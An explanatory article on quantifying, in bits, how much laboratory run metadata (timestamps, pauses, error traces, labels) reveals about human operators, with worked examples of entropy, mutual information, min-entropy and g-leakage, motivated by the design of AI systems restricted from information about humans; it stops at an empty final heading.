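# How Many Bits About Humans Laboratory Metadata Leaks

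## What laboratory records contain and what it means to count bits

Laboratory metadata is everything a laboratory records about how an experiment ran, rather than what it found. It includes start times, the length of each step, error codes, repeated steps and the names people give their files. Operators, the people who prepare, run or supervise experiments, leave traces in all of these, even where robots do the handling. The amount of information in these traces matters to proposals for a restricted science AI, an AI that receives scientific data but is deliberately kept by its designers from information about humans. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, provides methods for measuring that amount in bits.

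### The record of one run

An acoustic dispenser uses pulses of sound to move tiny droplets between plastic plates of small wells. One run might produce the record below. The entries are fictional, but commercial laboratory machines record every kind of field shown.

| Field | Entry | How it depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Tuesday, 09:47:12 | The operator had the plates ready and pressed Start |
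| Pause | 6 min 40 s | The machine stood idle until the operator loaded the next plate |
| Failed transfers | 3 of 312 | Someone filled the source plate, perhaps unevenly |
| Retry | 10:31:05, 3 wells | The operator noticed the failures and chose to repeat them |
| Volume | 250 nL requested, 245 nL delivered | Someone mixed the stock solution |
| Label | "buffer test REDO use this one" | The operator typed it |

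Hamilton's software for its pipetting robots records a user name, start and end times, pauses, error messages and a result for each run, and its run history also includes the computer's name. Benchling's *Beckman Coulter, Echo Plate Reformat Software Configuration Guide* describes a report from the Echo dispenser with a user name at the top and a time, requested volume, actual volume and status for every transfer.

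Instructions from the HKU Centre for PanorOmic Sciences for the same type of machine show how a person's actions affect these numbers. In *SOP Backman Echo650* (2024), the user puts the source plate on a gripper and clicks OK, then loads the destination plate and clicks OK again, so the time between clicks depends partly on how quickly the user handles the plates. In *SOP Beckman Echo650 20260129* (2026), a user whose transfers failed opens the record in a spreadsheet, edits the list of exceptions, imports it and runs the machine again for the missing volume. A retry 40 minutes after the failure therefore reflects when someone got round to editing the spreadsheet.

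The volume deviation is a weaker trace, since the fluid and the machine account for much of it, but people still affect it through what they put in the plate. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe early plates on which repeated measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the machines would dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Because the recipe changed, we can't infer from this drop how much two people following the same recipe would differ.

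The obvious first precaution is to delete the user name field, but the name can also appear in file paths. Under the 2024 instructions from Hong Kong, users save each protocol in a folder whose path contains the department, the group leader's name and the user's own name. Even with the file paths removed, the records still contain a timing trace (the sequence of timestamps and durations), an error trace (the sequence of failures, retries, aborted runs and measurement deviations) and any remaining free text.

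Laboratories choose how detailed these traces are, and their choices differ. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed several years of one microscope's use from its saved files. They want instruments to log far more than they do now, including unsaved adjustments, preview scans, aborted measurements, failed calibrations, and even the time people spend thinking. They argue, reasonably, that careful operation is hard to learn from successes alone. They would keep operators' identities inside the facility and replace them with pseudonyms in shared data. A consistent pseudonym hides a person's name but links all of their runs, and it leaves the timing trace unchanged.

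*A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (Vaidya, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a remotely controlled optics laboratory at MIT that keeps a much coarser record. A user can steer components by hand over the network, but the experimental trace holds only the laboratory's state before and after the session, so it omits every hesitation and correction in between.

### Why a designer would want a number

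Scientists need much of the metadata, because a sample that sat for 30 hours differs from one that sat for 20. The designer therefore has to decide which fields to keep and how finely to record them, and counting the bits each option leaks about humans makes the options comparable. Rounding start times to the day might remove more or less information about operators than deleting the free text, and intuition is a poor guide to which. The wish for a low number comes from the case for AI without human models. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that makes this case, prefers low mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences, and concedes that even abstract tasks leak a little about the people who set them.

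### Counting in bits

An example laboratory has 16 equally busy operators and an archive of 10,000 runs. An observer receives the record of one run, without the operator's name, and wants to know who was at the bench. The operator's identity is the *secret*, X, whose leakage we are counting. The observer sees the *record*, Y.

Before seeing the record, the observer assigns each possible value of the secret a probability between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). This set of probabilities is the *prior*. An observer who knows only the staff list gives each of the 16 operators a probability of 1/16.

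One *bit* is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the operators in the example laboratory are numbered from 1 to 16, asking whether the person's number is above 8 leaves eight candidates. A second such question leaves four, a third leaves two, and a fourth leaves one. Identifying an operator therefore takes four bits, or log₂ 16 = 4, where the base-2 logarithm counts how many times you can halve the candidates before one is left.

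Real laboratories are less tidy, and some people do more runs than others. Learning that something with probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so an unlikely answer is worth more than a likely one. *Entropy* is the average of this quantity over all the possible answers:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

With 16 equally likely operators, the formula gives 4 bits again. If one operator did half of all the runs and the other fifteen shared the rest equally, it would give 2.95 bits, because an observer could already make a decent guess. An observer with the duty roster might start with almost no uncertainty, so the record could leak almost nothing more about who was there. A figure in bits therefore means little without the prior behind it. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), a survey of ways to measure privacy, describes comparing settings by dividing the leaked amount by the entropy of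 the secret. One bit about identity would then be a quarter of the total when the 16 operators are equally likely, and about a third when one of them does half the runs.

The remaining piece is the *channel*, a table of the probability of each possible record given each value of the secret, with a row for each value and a column for each record. Suppose the AI sees only whether a run started before ten in the morning. Eight of the operators are early starters, who begin before ten on 90% of their runs, and the other eight do so on 10% of theirs. The channel then has sixteen rows, one for each operator, and two columns.

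When the observer sees an early start, the probability that each early starter did the run rises from 6.25% to 11.25%, and the probability for each late starter falls to 1.25%. The uncertainty, calculated as the entropy of these sixteen probabilities, falls from 4 bits to 3.47. A late start has the same effect with the groups swapped, so this one crude field leaks an average of 0.53 bits about who did the run. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) defines this quantity, mutual information, as the difference between the uncertainty about the secret before and after the observation.

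Half a bit from one run still leaves the observer with a long list of candidates. The archive holds 10,000 runs, however, and how much the observer learns from all of them depends on whether the secret changes from run to run or stays fixed.

### Floors and ceilings

A *floor* is the amount of leakage that someone has shown to occur, and a *ceiling* is an upper limit that someone has proved under stated assumptions. Confusing the two leads to false reassurance about how much the records leak.

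In the example laboratory, the identity of the person who did a run has an entropy of 4 bits, so no record of the run, however detailed, can leak more than 4 bits on average about who did it to an observer with that prior. If the AI sees only "before ten" or "after ten", the limit drops to 1 bit, because a field with two possible values cannot carry more. The leak computed above, 0.53 bits, is below both limits. The 1-bit limit assumes that the AI sees nothing else, so it would no longer hold if the AI also saw a file name with a timestamp.

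Trying to identify the operators gives a lower bound on the leak. An analyst could be given the records without the names and asked which of two groups of operators did each run. If the analyst is right nine times in ten for both groups, the records leak at least about half a bit. If the analyst fails, this shows very little, since someone with a better method or more records might succeed. A designer might naturally test the records by hiring a clever person to identify the operators, but that person's failure would not give an upper bound on the leak.

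### Records that AI systems already receive

AI systems already receive records of this kind. Smith and colleagues connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI calls it a cloud laboratory, meaning an automated wet lab that people run remotely through software while robots carry out the experiments and send back data. The researchers wanted to make a test protein more cheaply outside living cells. Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates of experiments covering 29,527 different mixtures.

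At first, Smith and colleagues gave the model only protein yields. From the fourth round, they also gave it raw fluorescence readings, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. Incubation was planned for 20 hours but could take up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

Each of these additions depends on people. Eight named staff members loaded and unloaded the machines, six monitored them remotely, and another eight prepared the batches of cell extract. If a lot number identifies a batch of extract, and each batch had one maker, then the lot number could reveal at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about which of the eight made it. The incubation time reflects how many other people wanted the machines that day, so it gives information about those people as a group rather than about any one operator.

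GPT-5's results improved sharply in the round when it received the metadata. The same round also introduced internet access, data-analysis tools, a rival group's published recipe and better cell extract. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes, so it gives no estimate of how much withholding the metadata would worsen the results. GPT-5 had internet access, so it was not a restricted science AI. The data connection is still relevant, because a restricted system in an automated laboratory would also need one.

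More automation reduces the human traces in laboratory records but does not remove them. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments, performed 11,382 hardware operations in a single cycle of writing data into DNA and reading it back, according to 江庆龄 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. Software schedules operations like these, so their timing presumably has little to do with anyone's habits. But people prepared the reagents, refilled the supplies and helped with a few equipment failures, as Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. A person's activity would stand out in the log entries around a breakdown, because software sets the timing of the rest. People can also make such repairs remotely, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, a report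 on laboratories that run around the clock.

Google's prototype wet laboratory keeps video and action logs of its robot's runs. 张梦然 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes these as material for researchers to review, while the experimental results go to the model. The separation is less clear in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which presents an AI agent that runs chemistry experiments and takes typed instructions from an operator. When the operator asks for a log of all the experiments so far, the agent writes a file whose name contains the time, 03:29:30 UTC on 25 July 2026. The file name therefore shows when a person was at the keyboard, give or take the agent's delay, though nobody set out to record this.

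### No direct measurement

Searches up to December 2026 found no published measurement, in bits, of what laboratory metadata reveals about operators. In the nearest work, Kalinin and colleagues recover a good deal about how people used a microscope but do not examine how well the records would distinguish one operator from another. The gap is not very surprising, because people who keep instrument logs want better experiments, privacy researchers mostly study phones, networks and medical files, and few people have had a reason to combine the two subjects.

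Figures for laboratories therefore have to be calculated from studies done for other purposes, such as those of experimenter effects, instrument archives and activity logs. The arithmetic is often simple. *An Identity and Interaction Based Network Forensic Analysis* (2025) tried to identify 27 computer users from their network traffic, and its classifier ranked the right person first 50.2% of the time and in the top five 71% of the time. The study reports accuracy, not bits, but if all 27 users were equally likely beforehand, a blind guess would be right one time in 27. The traffic made a correct first guess about 13.6 times as likely, a gain of roughly 3.8 bits (log₂ 13.6) out of the 4.75 needed to identify one of 27 users.

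This 3.8 bits is min-entropy leakage, which measures the improvement in a single guess, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.53 bits of mutual information above. It is also a lower bound, and it applies to network traffic. The study required at least 28 interactions per application from each user, whereas the dispenser run at the start of this section contains a start time, one pause and one retry.

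## Which facts about humans the count covers

The 3.8 bits in the network study were about which of 27 people was at the keyboard. The same traffic might show whether that person was tired, or that office workers in general stop for lunch, but each of those facts would need its own count. A figure for "bits about humans" is therefore undefined until someone specifies which fact it covers.

The choice of secret affects the result in the example laboratory. Knowing whether a run began before ten gave an observer 0.53 bits about who did it, which is 13% of the information needed to identify the operator. If the secret is instead whether the operator is one of the eight early starters, it contains only 1 bit, and the start time still leaks 0.53 bits, or 53% of it. If the secret is whether the operator is left-handed, and the laboratory has two left-handers, one an early starter and one a late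 starter, the start time leaks nothing.

### Four secrets and their sizes

A designer might want to withhold four kinds of fact about humans. The table gives an example of each, with its entropy before the observer has seen any record.

| Secret | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which of the 16 operators did this run? | 4 bits |
| Lasting trait | Is the operator left-handed? | 0.49 bits if 10.6% of people are |
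| Passing state | Was the operator short of sleep? | 1 bit if true of half the runs, 0.29 if true of one in 20 |
| General regularity | Do people make more mistakes late in the day? | 1 bit to an observer with no idea, 0.08 to one who is 99% sure |

The number of bits needed to identify the **operator** depends on how many people it could be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, estimates that identifying a random person on Earth takes just under 33 bits. The example laboratory's staff list therefore provides about 29 of those bits before the observer opens the archive.

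Lasting traits include skill, sex and handedness. *Human handedness* (2020), which pools hundreds of studies, estimates that 10.6% of people are left-handed, but the figure ranges from 9.3% to 18.1% depending on the definition, so handedness is worth between 0.45 and 0.68 bits. The experimenter's sex, which can affect measurements on laboratory mice, is worth 1 bit if the staff is evenly split. The number of bits for skill depends on how many grades someone chooses to distinguish.

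Timing alone can reveal traits. Udandarao, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference of Soft Biometrics from Typing Patterns*, used the key timings of 117 people to predict their gender with 93% accuracy and how much they looked at the keyboard with 96%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 62% and 68% of the participants, respectively. These were the best results from many combinations of device, text and algorithm, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy. Key timings are also far more detailed than a dispenser log. The researchers left out handedness, which carried just 0.2 bits in that group because only one participant was left-handed.

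If an observer knows the staff well enough to look up everyone's handedness, a record can't leak more about the operator's handedness than it leaks about who the operator is. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) discusses limits of this kind on "Dalenius leakage", which is leakage about anything correlated with the original secret. The limit fails if the observer has only a list of names, because the record could then reveal something about a person the observer has already identified.

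Fatigue, distraction and who is on duty can change from one run to the next, so a limit on leakage about identity does not cover them. In *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed 366 first-year doctors through 45,042 typing sessions. Typing speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at roughly 0.1 standard deviations above each doctor's own average, and after 15.3 hours it was about as far below that average. If speeds at both times follow bell curves of the same width, one session gives about 0.007 bits about which of the two times it came from.

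Even that assumes the observer knows how fast the person normally types. The doctors' averages ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 characters per second, so an observer who couldn't link the sessions might easily mistake a slow typist for a tired one. A consistent pseudonym would let the observer link them. Error traces can also change with the time of day. In *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, a six-week study at a university, people used the backspace key more often in the afternoon.

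Logs record very little of what people do from moment to moment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that a person's total behaviour amounts to about 10 bits per second, which critics consider too low because it neglects the unconscious control of movement. At that rate, an operator would produce about 4,000 bits of behaviour during the dispenser's pause of 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The log records only the length of the pause, which can carry at most 11.8 bits if it is under an hour and recorded to the second.

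**General regularities** are facts about people at large, such as whether they make more mistakes late in the day. Privacy research mostly excludes them on purpose. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives the example of a smoker, Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer, as they would have whether or not she took part. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result, does not protect Mary from this, because such findings are the purpose of the study.

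The designer of a restricted science AI worries instead about general knowledge of how people think and what they want, which is largely what the case for AI without human models is about. A system could acquire this knowledge while every operator stayed anonymous. It is also the hardest information to quantify, because nobody has a full list of the questions to count. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about human behaviour are worth 10 bits if both answers to each are equally likely.

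### One operator, coded operators and no operator

In a laboratory with one operator, an observer who knows the staff learns zero bits from the records about who did a run. The records may still show when that operator is tired, and perhaps whether they are left-handed, so a designer who reported only the zero would be accurate but misleading. The observer also has nobody to compare the operator with, so can't easily tell a personal quirk from something most people do.

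When a laboratory records codes instead of names, an observer who wants to identify a run's operator must learn both the code and whose code it is. Suppose the example laboratory replaces its 16 names with the letters A to P. The code column leaks all 4 bits about which letter goes with a run, but nothing about the name to an observer who can't match letters to people. The full key linking letters to names is worth about 44 bits (log₂ 16!), but a single file path containing both a name and a letter supplies 4 of those bits and identifies the operator of roughly 625 runs.

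Even when a run is fully automated, a person has usually decided what the robot should do. According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, an abstract task is likely to leak more about its designers when they have tuned it to stand in for problems people care about.

Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a classifier to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors a molecule came from, given only its structure. They took the molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological effects. The classifier's first guess was right 27% of the time, and its first five guesses included the right author 60% of the time. Its average log-loss, an error score, was 3.66, against 7.53 for a model that used only how common each author was. If those scores use natural logarithms, as they appear to, the structure supplied about 5.6 of the 10.8 bits needed to pick one author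 from 1,815.

That is a lot of information from data with no timestamps, error codes or names. It is better read as information about research groups than about individuals, since Blevins and Quigley treat each author as a stand-in for a group and accept any of a paper's authors as a correct answer. They also found that information about authors was hard to separate from the science. A second model was given only the target protein and the guessed authors, yet it predicted whether a molecule would be active almost as well as a model given the molecule's structure. Both were mediocre, scoring about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting the metadata would not have removed the information about authors, because it was in the choice of molecules.

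### A habit shared by everyone

If every operator in a laboratory has the same habit, an observer can't use it to tell them apart, but can still learn something about people from it.

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) documented such a habit in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They studied crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a type of nitrogen-containing molecule. In a public database of crystal structures, 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the 5,010 structures. According to the records of their own laboratory, at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, three students had run 557 reactions over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

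Jia and colleagues found no evidence that the popular amines worked better than the others. They tested 55 amines sold at similar prices: 27 popular, 16 unpopular and 12 missing from the database. For each amine, they drew about ten random combinations of pH and amine quantity, with values near the published recipe the most likely. The students who ran and scored these 548 reactions did not know which amines were popular. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and with 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference that could easily be chance.

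Jia and colleagues next trained machine learning models to predict which reactions would succeed. They limited the training data to the 37 amines in both datasets, which left 467 human-chosen reactions and 370 random ones. They then tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 amines that were not in the training data.

| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best model | 69% | 79% |
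| Successful reactions it identified, out of 41 | 19 | 35 |

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the test reactions were also random, which presumably favoured the models trained on random reactions. Each figure also comes from the best of seven classifiers, and the supplement shows that the random data gave higher accuracy for only four of them. A follow-up test on six amines gave the random data some further support. Only the model trained on random data identified promising conditions that the other model had ruled out, and at least one of these worked for each amine. The evidence that people copied one another's choices is still stronger than the evidence about how much this copying harms a model.

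Jia and colleagues distinguish individual quirks, which add unrelated noise to a dataset, from social influences, which can push everyone's choices the same way. The pH column clearly shows shared behaviour. Nearly all the students chose pH 8, so the column leaks very little about which student ran a reaction. But the random procedure would pick pH 8 only about 19% of the time. If the students had always chosen it, and half of the reactions in a combined dataset were theirs, the pH alone would leak about 0.6 bits about whether a person or a program chose the conditions.

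Another column did identify the students. In their supplement, Jia and colleagues explain that each reaction number consists of the experimenter's initials, a notebook page and the number of the reaction on that page. The initials show which paper notebook to consult, but they also fully identify the experimenter. The article mentions three students, while its list of contributions gives the initials of four people who devised and performed the human-chosen reactions. The experimenter's identity therefore carries at most 1.58 bits if there were three experimenters, or 2 bits if there were four. Anyone with the article can match the initials to full names.

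So the same dataset had a column of initials that identified individuals and another column that mostly revealed a habit they shared. The second column would still have revealed the habit if the initials had been removed.

### What the AI already knows

In an example from EFF, a stranger's star sign is worth 3.58 bits towards identifying them, but nothing to someone who already has their birthday. *Conditional mutual information* makes the same allowance for what an AI already knows, written K:

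I(X;Y|K) = H(X|K) − H(X|Y,K)

H(X|K) is the average uncertainty about the secret X given the knowledge K, and H(X|Y,K) is the uncertainty left once the AI has also seen the record Y. For a particular trained model, the model's own probabilities for the secret replace the prior.

Suppose two models receive the same laboratory log, one trained on internet text and the other only on scientific data. The secret is whether people make more mistakes late in the day. The internet text includes many complaints about long shifts, and the model trained on it assigns a 99% probability that they do. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so no log can add more than that on average. If the science-only model assigns a probability of 50%, the same log could add up to 1 bit.

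The low figure for the internet-trained model is no comfort to a designer who wants an AI that knows little about humans. It is low because the model had already learned the fact. The total is the sum of what the model knew and what the record added:

I(X;K,Y) = I(X;K) + I(X;Y|K)

The secret could instead be which of the 16 operators did a particular run. Neither model's training data included the duty roster, so both start with 4 bits of uncertainty. If both have the operators' usual hours, the start time reduces each model's uncertainty by 0.53 bits. A log can therefore give the first model almost no new information about humans in general and still help it identify the people in one laboratory.

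The internet-trained model might even learn more about the operators than the other one does, because prior knowledge can make a record more revealing. *Abstract Hidden Markov Models* (2017) repeats a well-known example in which the remark that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman reveals his height only to someone with a database that gives the average. Similarly, initials in a reaction number reveal more to a model trained on the article's list of contributors, and a hastily typed label may reveal more to one trained on the operator's other writing.

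Even a model trained only on scientific data has some information about humans, because the data reflects the choices of the people who produced it. But the model may not be able to identify them as choices. From the 557 human-chosen reactions alone, it would struggle to determine whether pH 8 was common because chemists copied a recipe or because other values failed. The random reactions help distinguish these explanations, and the published dataset labels each reaction "Human" or "Triangle" (for the triangular probability distribution used to generate the random ones). Adding random experiments to correct a biased dataset could therefore teach a restricted science AI more about human preferences, unless its designers also removed the human-chosen runs.

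## Measures of leakage from a single record

Even after a designer has chosen a secret, the number of bits a record leaks about it depends on how we score what the observer learns. The 0.53 bits that a start time gives about the operator measure a fall in average uncertainty, while the 3.8 bits from network traffic measure an improvement in a single guess. Two fictional logs from the example laboratory show how much these scores can differ.

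Log A's name field shows the right operator on half of the runs and one of the other 15 at random on the rest. Log B shows only which of two eight-person shifts was on duty. As before, the observer initially considers all 16 operators equally likely.

### Average uncertainty and a single guess

There are two equivalent ways to write mutual information, the average fall in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂( p(y|x) / p(y) )

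Here p(y|x) is the channel's probability of record y given secret x, and p(y) is the overall probability of y. Each term compares how often one operator produces a record with how often the whole laboratory does, and the sum averages these comparisons over all operators and records.

After seeing a name in Log A, the observer gives that operator a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 15 a probability of 1/30. The remaining uncertainty is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 30 = 2.95 bits, so the log leaks 4 − 2.95 = 1.05 bits. Log B leaves eight equally likely operators, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so it leaks 1 bit. The two logs are almost equally revealing by this measure, but an observer who has to name the operator will be right half the time with Log A and one time in eight with Log B.

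Min-entropy leakage measures that difference directly. It starts from the secret's *vulnerability*, V, which is the chance that the observer's best single guess is right:

V(X) = max p(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y|x)

Min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

The first line gives the observer's chance of guessing the operator correctly before seeing the record, when the best guess is the most likely operator. The second gives the chance after seeing it, adding up the chances of being right across all possible records when the observer makes the best guess for each. The third line converts the improvement into bits, counting each doubling of the chance as one bit. Log A raises the chance from 1/16 to 1/2, a factor of eight, so it leaks 3 bits. Log B doubles the chance to 1/8 and leaks 1 bit.

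The second formula averages the chances of success before taking the logarithm. *Quantitative Information Leakage*, a set of lecture slides from École Polytechnique, warns that averaging the logarithms instead can produce negative leakage, which would mean that seeing a record made an observer worse at guessing.

### Smith's objection to mutual information

In 2009, researchers were converging on mutual information as the standard measure of leakage. Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, argued that year that it can understate a large threat. He accepted that it is zero for programs that leak nothing, but questioned whether its other values indicate how easily an attacker could guess the secret. *Quantitative security* (2025), an Aarhus University course lecture, reproduces the central pages of his paper.

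Smith's example has two small programs that handle a secret whole number. The number can have any length in his version, but the table uses 64 binary digits, with every value equally likely. The first program prints the secret number if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the number's last nine binary digits.

| | Prints multiples of eight | Prints the last nine digits |
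|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the number | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The second program leaks slightly more as measured by mutual information, although the first reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time. This is because mutual information is an average, and the first program reveals almost nothing the rest of the time.

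Laboratory records can be just as uneven. If operators type their names into one label in eight and the other labels contain nothing useful, the labels leak an average of 0.5 bits about who did a run, slightly less than the start time does. But they identify the operator with certainty in about 1,250 of the 10,000 runs, which the start time never does.

Fano's inequality uses the observer's remaining uncertainty to give a lower bound on the probability that a guess is wrong. With 16 operators, the bound is (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ 15. This is 50% for Log A and 51% for Log B. The true failure rates are 50% and 87.5%, so the bound is exact for Log A and very weak for Log B. Smith makes a similar comparison and concludes that nobody can strengthen the inequality much in general, because it is already nearly exact for some channels.

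The average number of guesses isn't a helpful measure either. An observer who tries names in order of probability needs 5 guesses on average with Log A and 4.5 with Log B, which makes Log B look slightly more revealing. Log A's average is higher because the observer has to work through a long list of names whenever the name field is wrong.

Smith also describes a limitation of min-entropy leakage, which is that it can assign the same value to programs that leak in different ways. A third program prints all but the last three binary digits of the secret. It leaks 61 bits by this measure, the same as the program that prints multiples of eight, but it always leaves eight candidates, while the other program reveals the full number one time in eight. Which is worse depends on what the observer wants the number for.

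These measures all average over the records a laboratory might produce. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) instead scores the one record an observer has seen, and proves that these scores average to the usual vulnerability. A laboratory reviewing a label that contains someone's full name would want the score for that label, since the average over all labels would be far lower.

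### Scoring other kinds of guess

A record can be informative without changing anyone's best guess. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people. If 0.8% of people have cancer, a positive result raises the probability of cancer to about 9%. "No cancer" is still the best guess after either result, so the test's min-entropy leakage is zero.

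The same is true of the start time if one of the early starters does half of the laboratory's runs and the other 15 operators share the rest equally. The observer's best guess is that person before seeing the record, and still is even if the record shows a late start. Min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, while mutual information is 0.43 bits.

*Gain functions* deal with this by letting an analyst specify what the observer is trying to do. A gain function g(w,x) assigns a score to each possible guess w when the true secret is x. The guess need not be a single operator: it could be a shift, a shortlist or an approximate level of skill. The formulas then follow the same pattern as before:

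V_g(X) = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w,x)

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x)

g-leakage = log₂( V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X) )

The first line is the observer's best average score without the record, and the second is the best average score with it. If the score is 1 for naming the right operator and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. The table shows how two other tasks change the comparison between the logs.

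| Observer scores 1 for | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the operator | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Including the operator in a shortlist of three | 1.60 bits | 1 bit |
| Naming the operator's shift | 0.55 bits | 1 bit |

An observer who only wants to know the shift learns more from Log B, which always shows it correctly. The name in Log A belongs to someone on the right shift 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

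For the cancer test, Alvim and colleagues use a gain function that weights correctly identifying a cancer 124 times as heavily as correctly identifying a healthy person, which cancels the effect of cancer being rare. The leakage for the same test and patients rises from zero to 0.87 bits.

Ratios can also make very different improvements look equal. Alvim and colleagues describe a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. For an observer who wants the complete list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an observer who wants any single password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, so both improvements count as 10 bits.

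Alvim and colleagues therefore also study *additive* leakage, the difference V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X). When the observer tries to name the operator, additive leakage is 44 percentage points with Log A and 6 with Log B. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that leakage matters only when both the ratio and the difference are large. The threshold for "large" depends on what the observer could do with a correct guess.

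### Removing the prior

Min-entropy leakage and mutual information both depend on the prior, which a designer may not know. A natural response is to take the worst case. *Capacity* is the largest mutual information that a channel gives under any prior, and *min-capacity* is the largest min-entropy leakage:

C = max over priors of I(X;Y)

Min-capacity = max over priors of log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) ) = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

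The last expression is surprisingly simple. It involves no search through priors, only the largest number in each column of the channel. For the start time, the calculation looks like this:

| | Before ten | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 8 early starters | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Each of the 8 late starters | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Largest entry | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The largest entries in each column add up to 1.8, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits. If every operator produced the same mix of records, the rows would be identical and the sum would be 1, giving zero bits. If every record identified its operator, the sum would be 16, giving 4 bits.

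École Polytechnique's slides prove the formula in two steps. The first shows that no prior can do better. In the numerator of the ratio, each term contains p(x), the prior probability of the operator whom the observer guesses, and this is never larger than the highest prior probability of all. Substituting the highest one can therefore only increase the total:

Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y|x) ≤ max_x p(x) × Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

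Dividing both sides by V(X), that same highest probability, shows that the ratio is at most the sum of the largest entries. The second step shows that the ratio reaches this limit when all operators are equally likely. In that case p(x) is the same for every operator, so the substitution changes nothing and the two sides are equal.

With 16 equally likely operators, min-entropy leakage therefore always equals min-capacity. Log A has 16 columns, one for each name, and the largest entry in each is 1/2. These entries add up to 8, which gives a min-capacity of 3 bits. Log B has two columns, each with a largest entry of 1, so the sum is 2 and the min-capacity is 1 bit. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) uses the same equality when comparing measures of leakage for methods that protect each person's data separately.

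The capacities of the two logs, 1.05 bits and 1 bit, equal their mutual information with equally likely operators. Taking the worst prior therefore doesn't fix the problem Smith identified, because Log A's capacity is still far below the 3 bits that an observer gains in guessing. Capacity is the highest rate at which a cooperative sender could transmit messages reliably through the channel, but an operator who leaves traces by accident isn't sending messages, and an observer can benefit from guesses that are often wrong.

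### A limit for every prior and every score

Min-capacity covers much more than guessing the operator's name. A result that Alvim and colleagues call the Miracle Theorem makes it an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function:

log₂( V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X) ) ≤ log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

In the example laboratory, Log B can therefore at most double an observer's expected score on any task that depends only on who the operator was. This limit holds whether the observer wants a name, a shift, a shortlist or an estimate of seniority, and whether or not they already know the duty roster.

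The proof repeats the substitution above with a different quantity. For each record, we replace every p(y|x) with the largest entry in that column. Since the scores are never negative, this cannot lower the observer's expected score. The largest entry does not depend on x, so it moves outside the inner sum, leaving the best expected score without the record. The posterior score is therefore at most the prior score multiplied by the sum of the columns' largest entries.

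The proof fails if scores can be negative. Suppose an observer gains 1 point for a correct name, loses half a point for a wrong one and can also decline to guess. Without a record, the observer does best by declining, for an expected score of zero. With Log A, the observer does best by naming the person shown, for an expected score of a quarter of a point. The ratio of these scores is infinite even though the gain is only a quarter of a point, so additive leakage is the better measure when wrong guesses lose points.

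Min-capacity limits the leakage for every prior belief about who did the run, but not for every kind of background knowledge. If the laboratory replaces names with the letters A to P, an observer without the key has a channel with 16 identical rows and a min-capacity of zero. For an observer with the key, the same letters have a min-capacity of 4 bits. A designer who wants the limit to hold for both observers has to calculate it from the channel of the observer with the key.

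### When nobody knows what the observer wants

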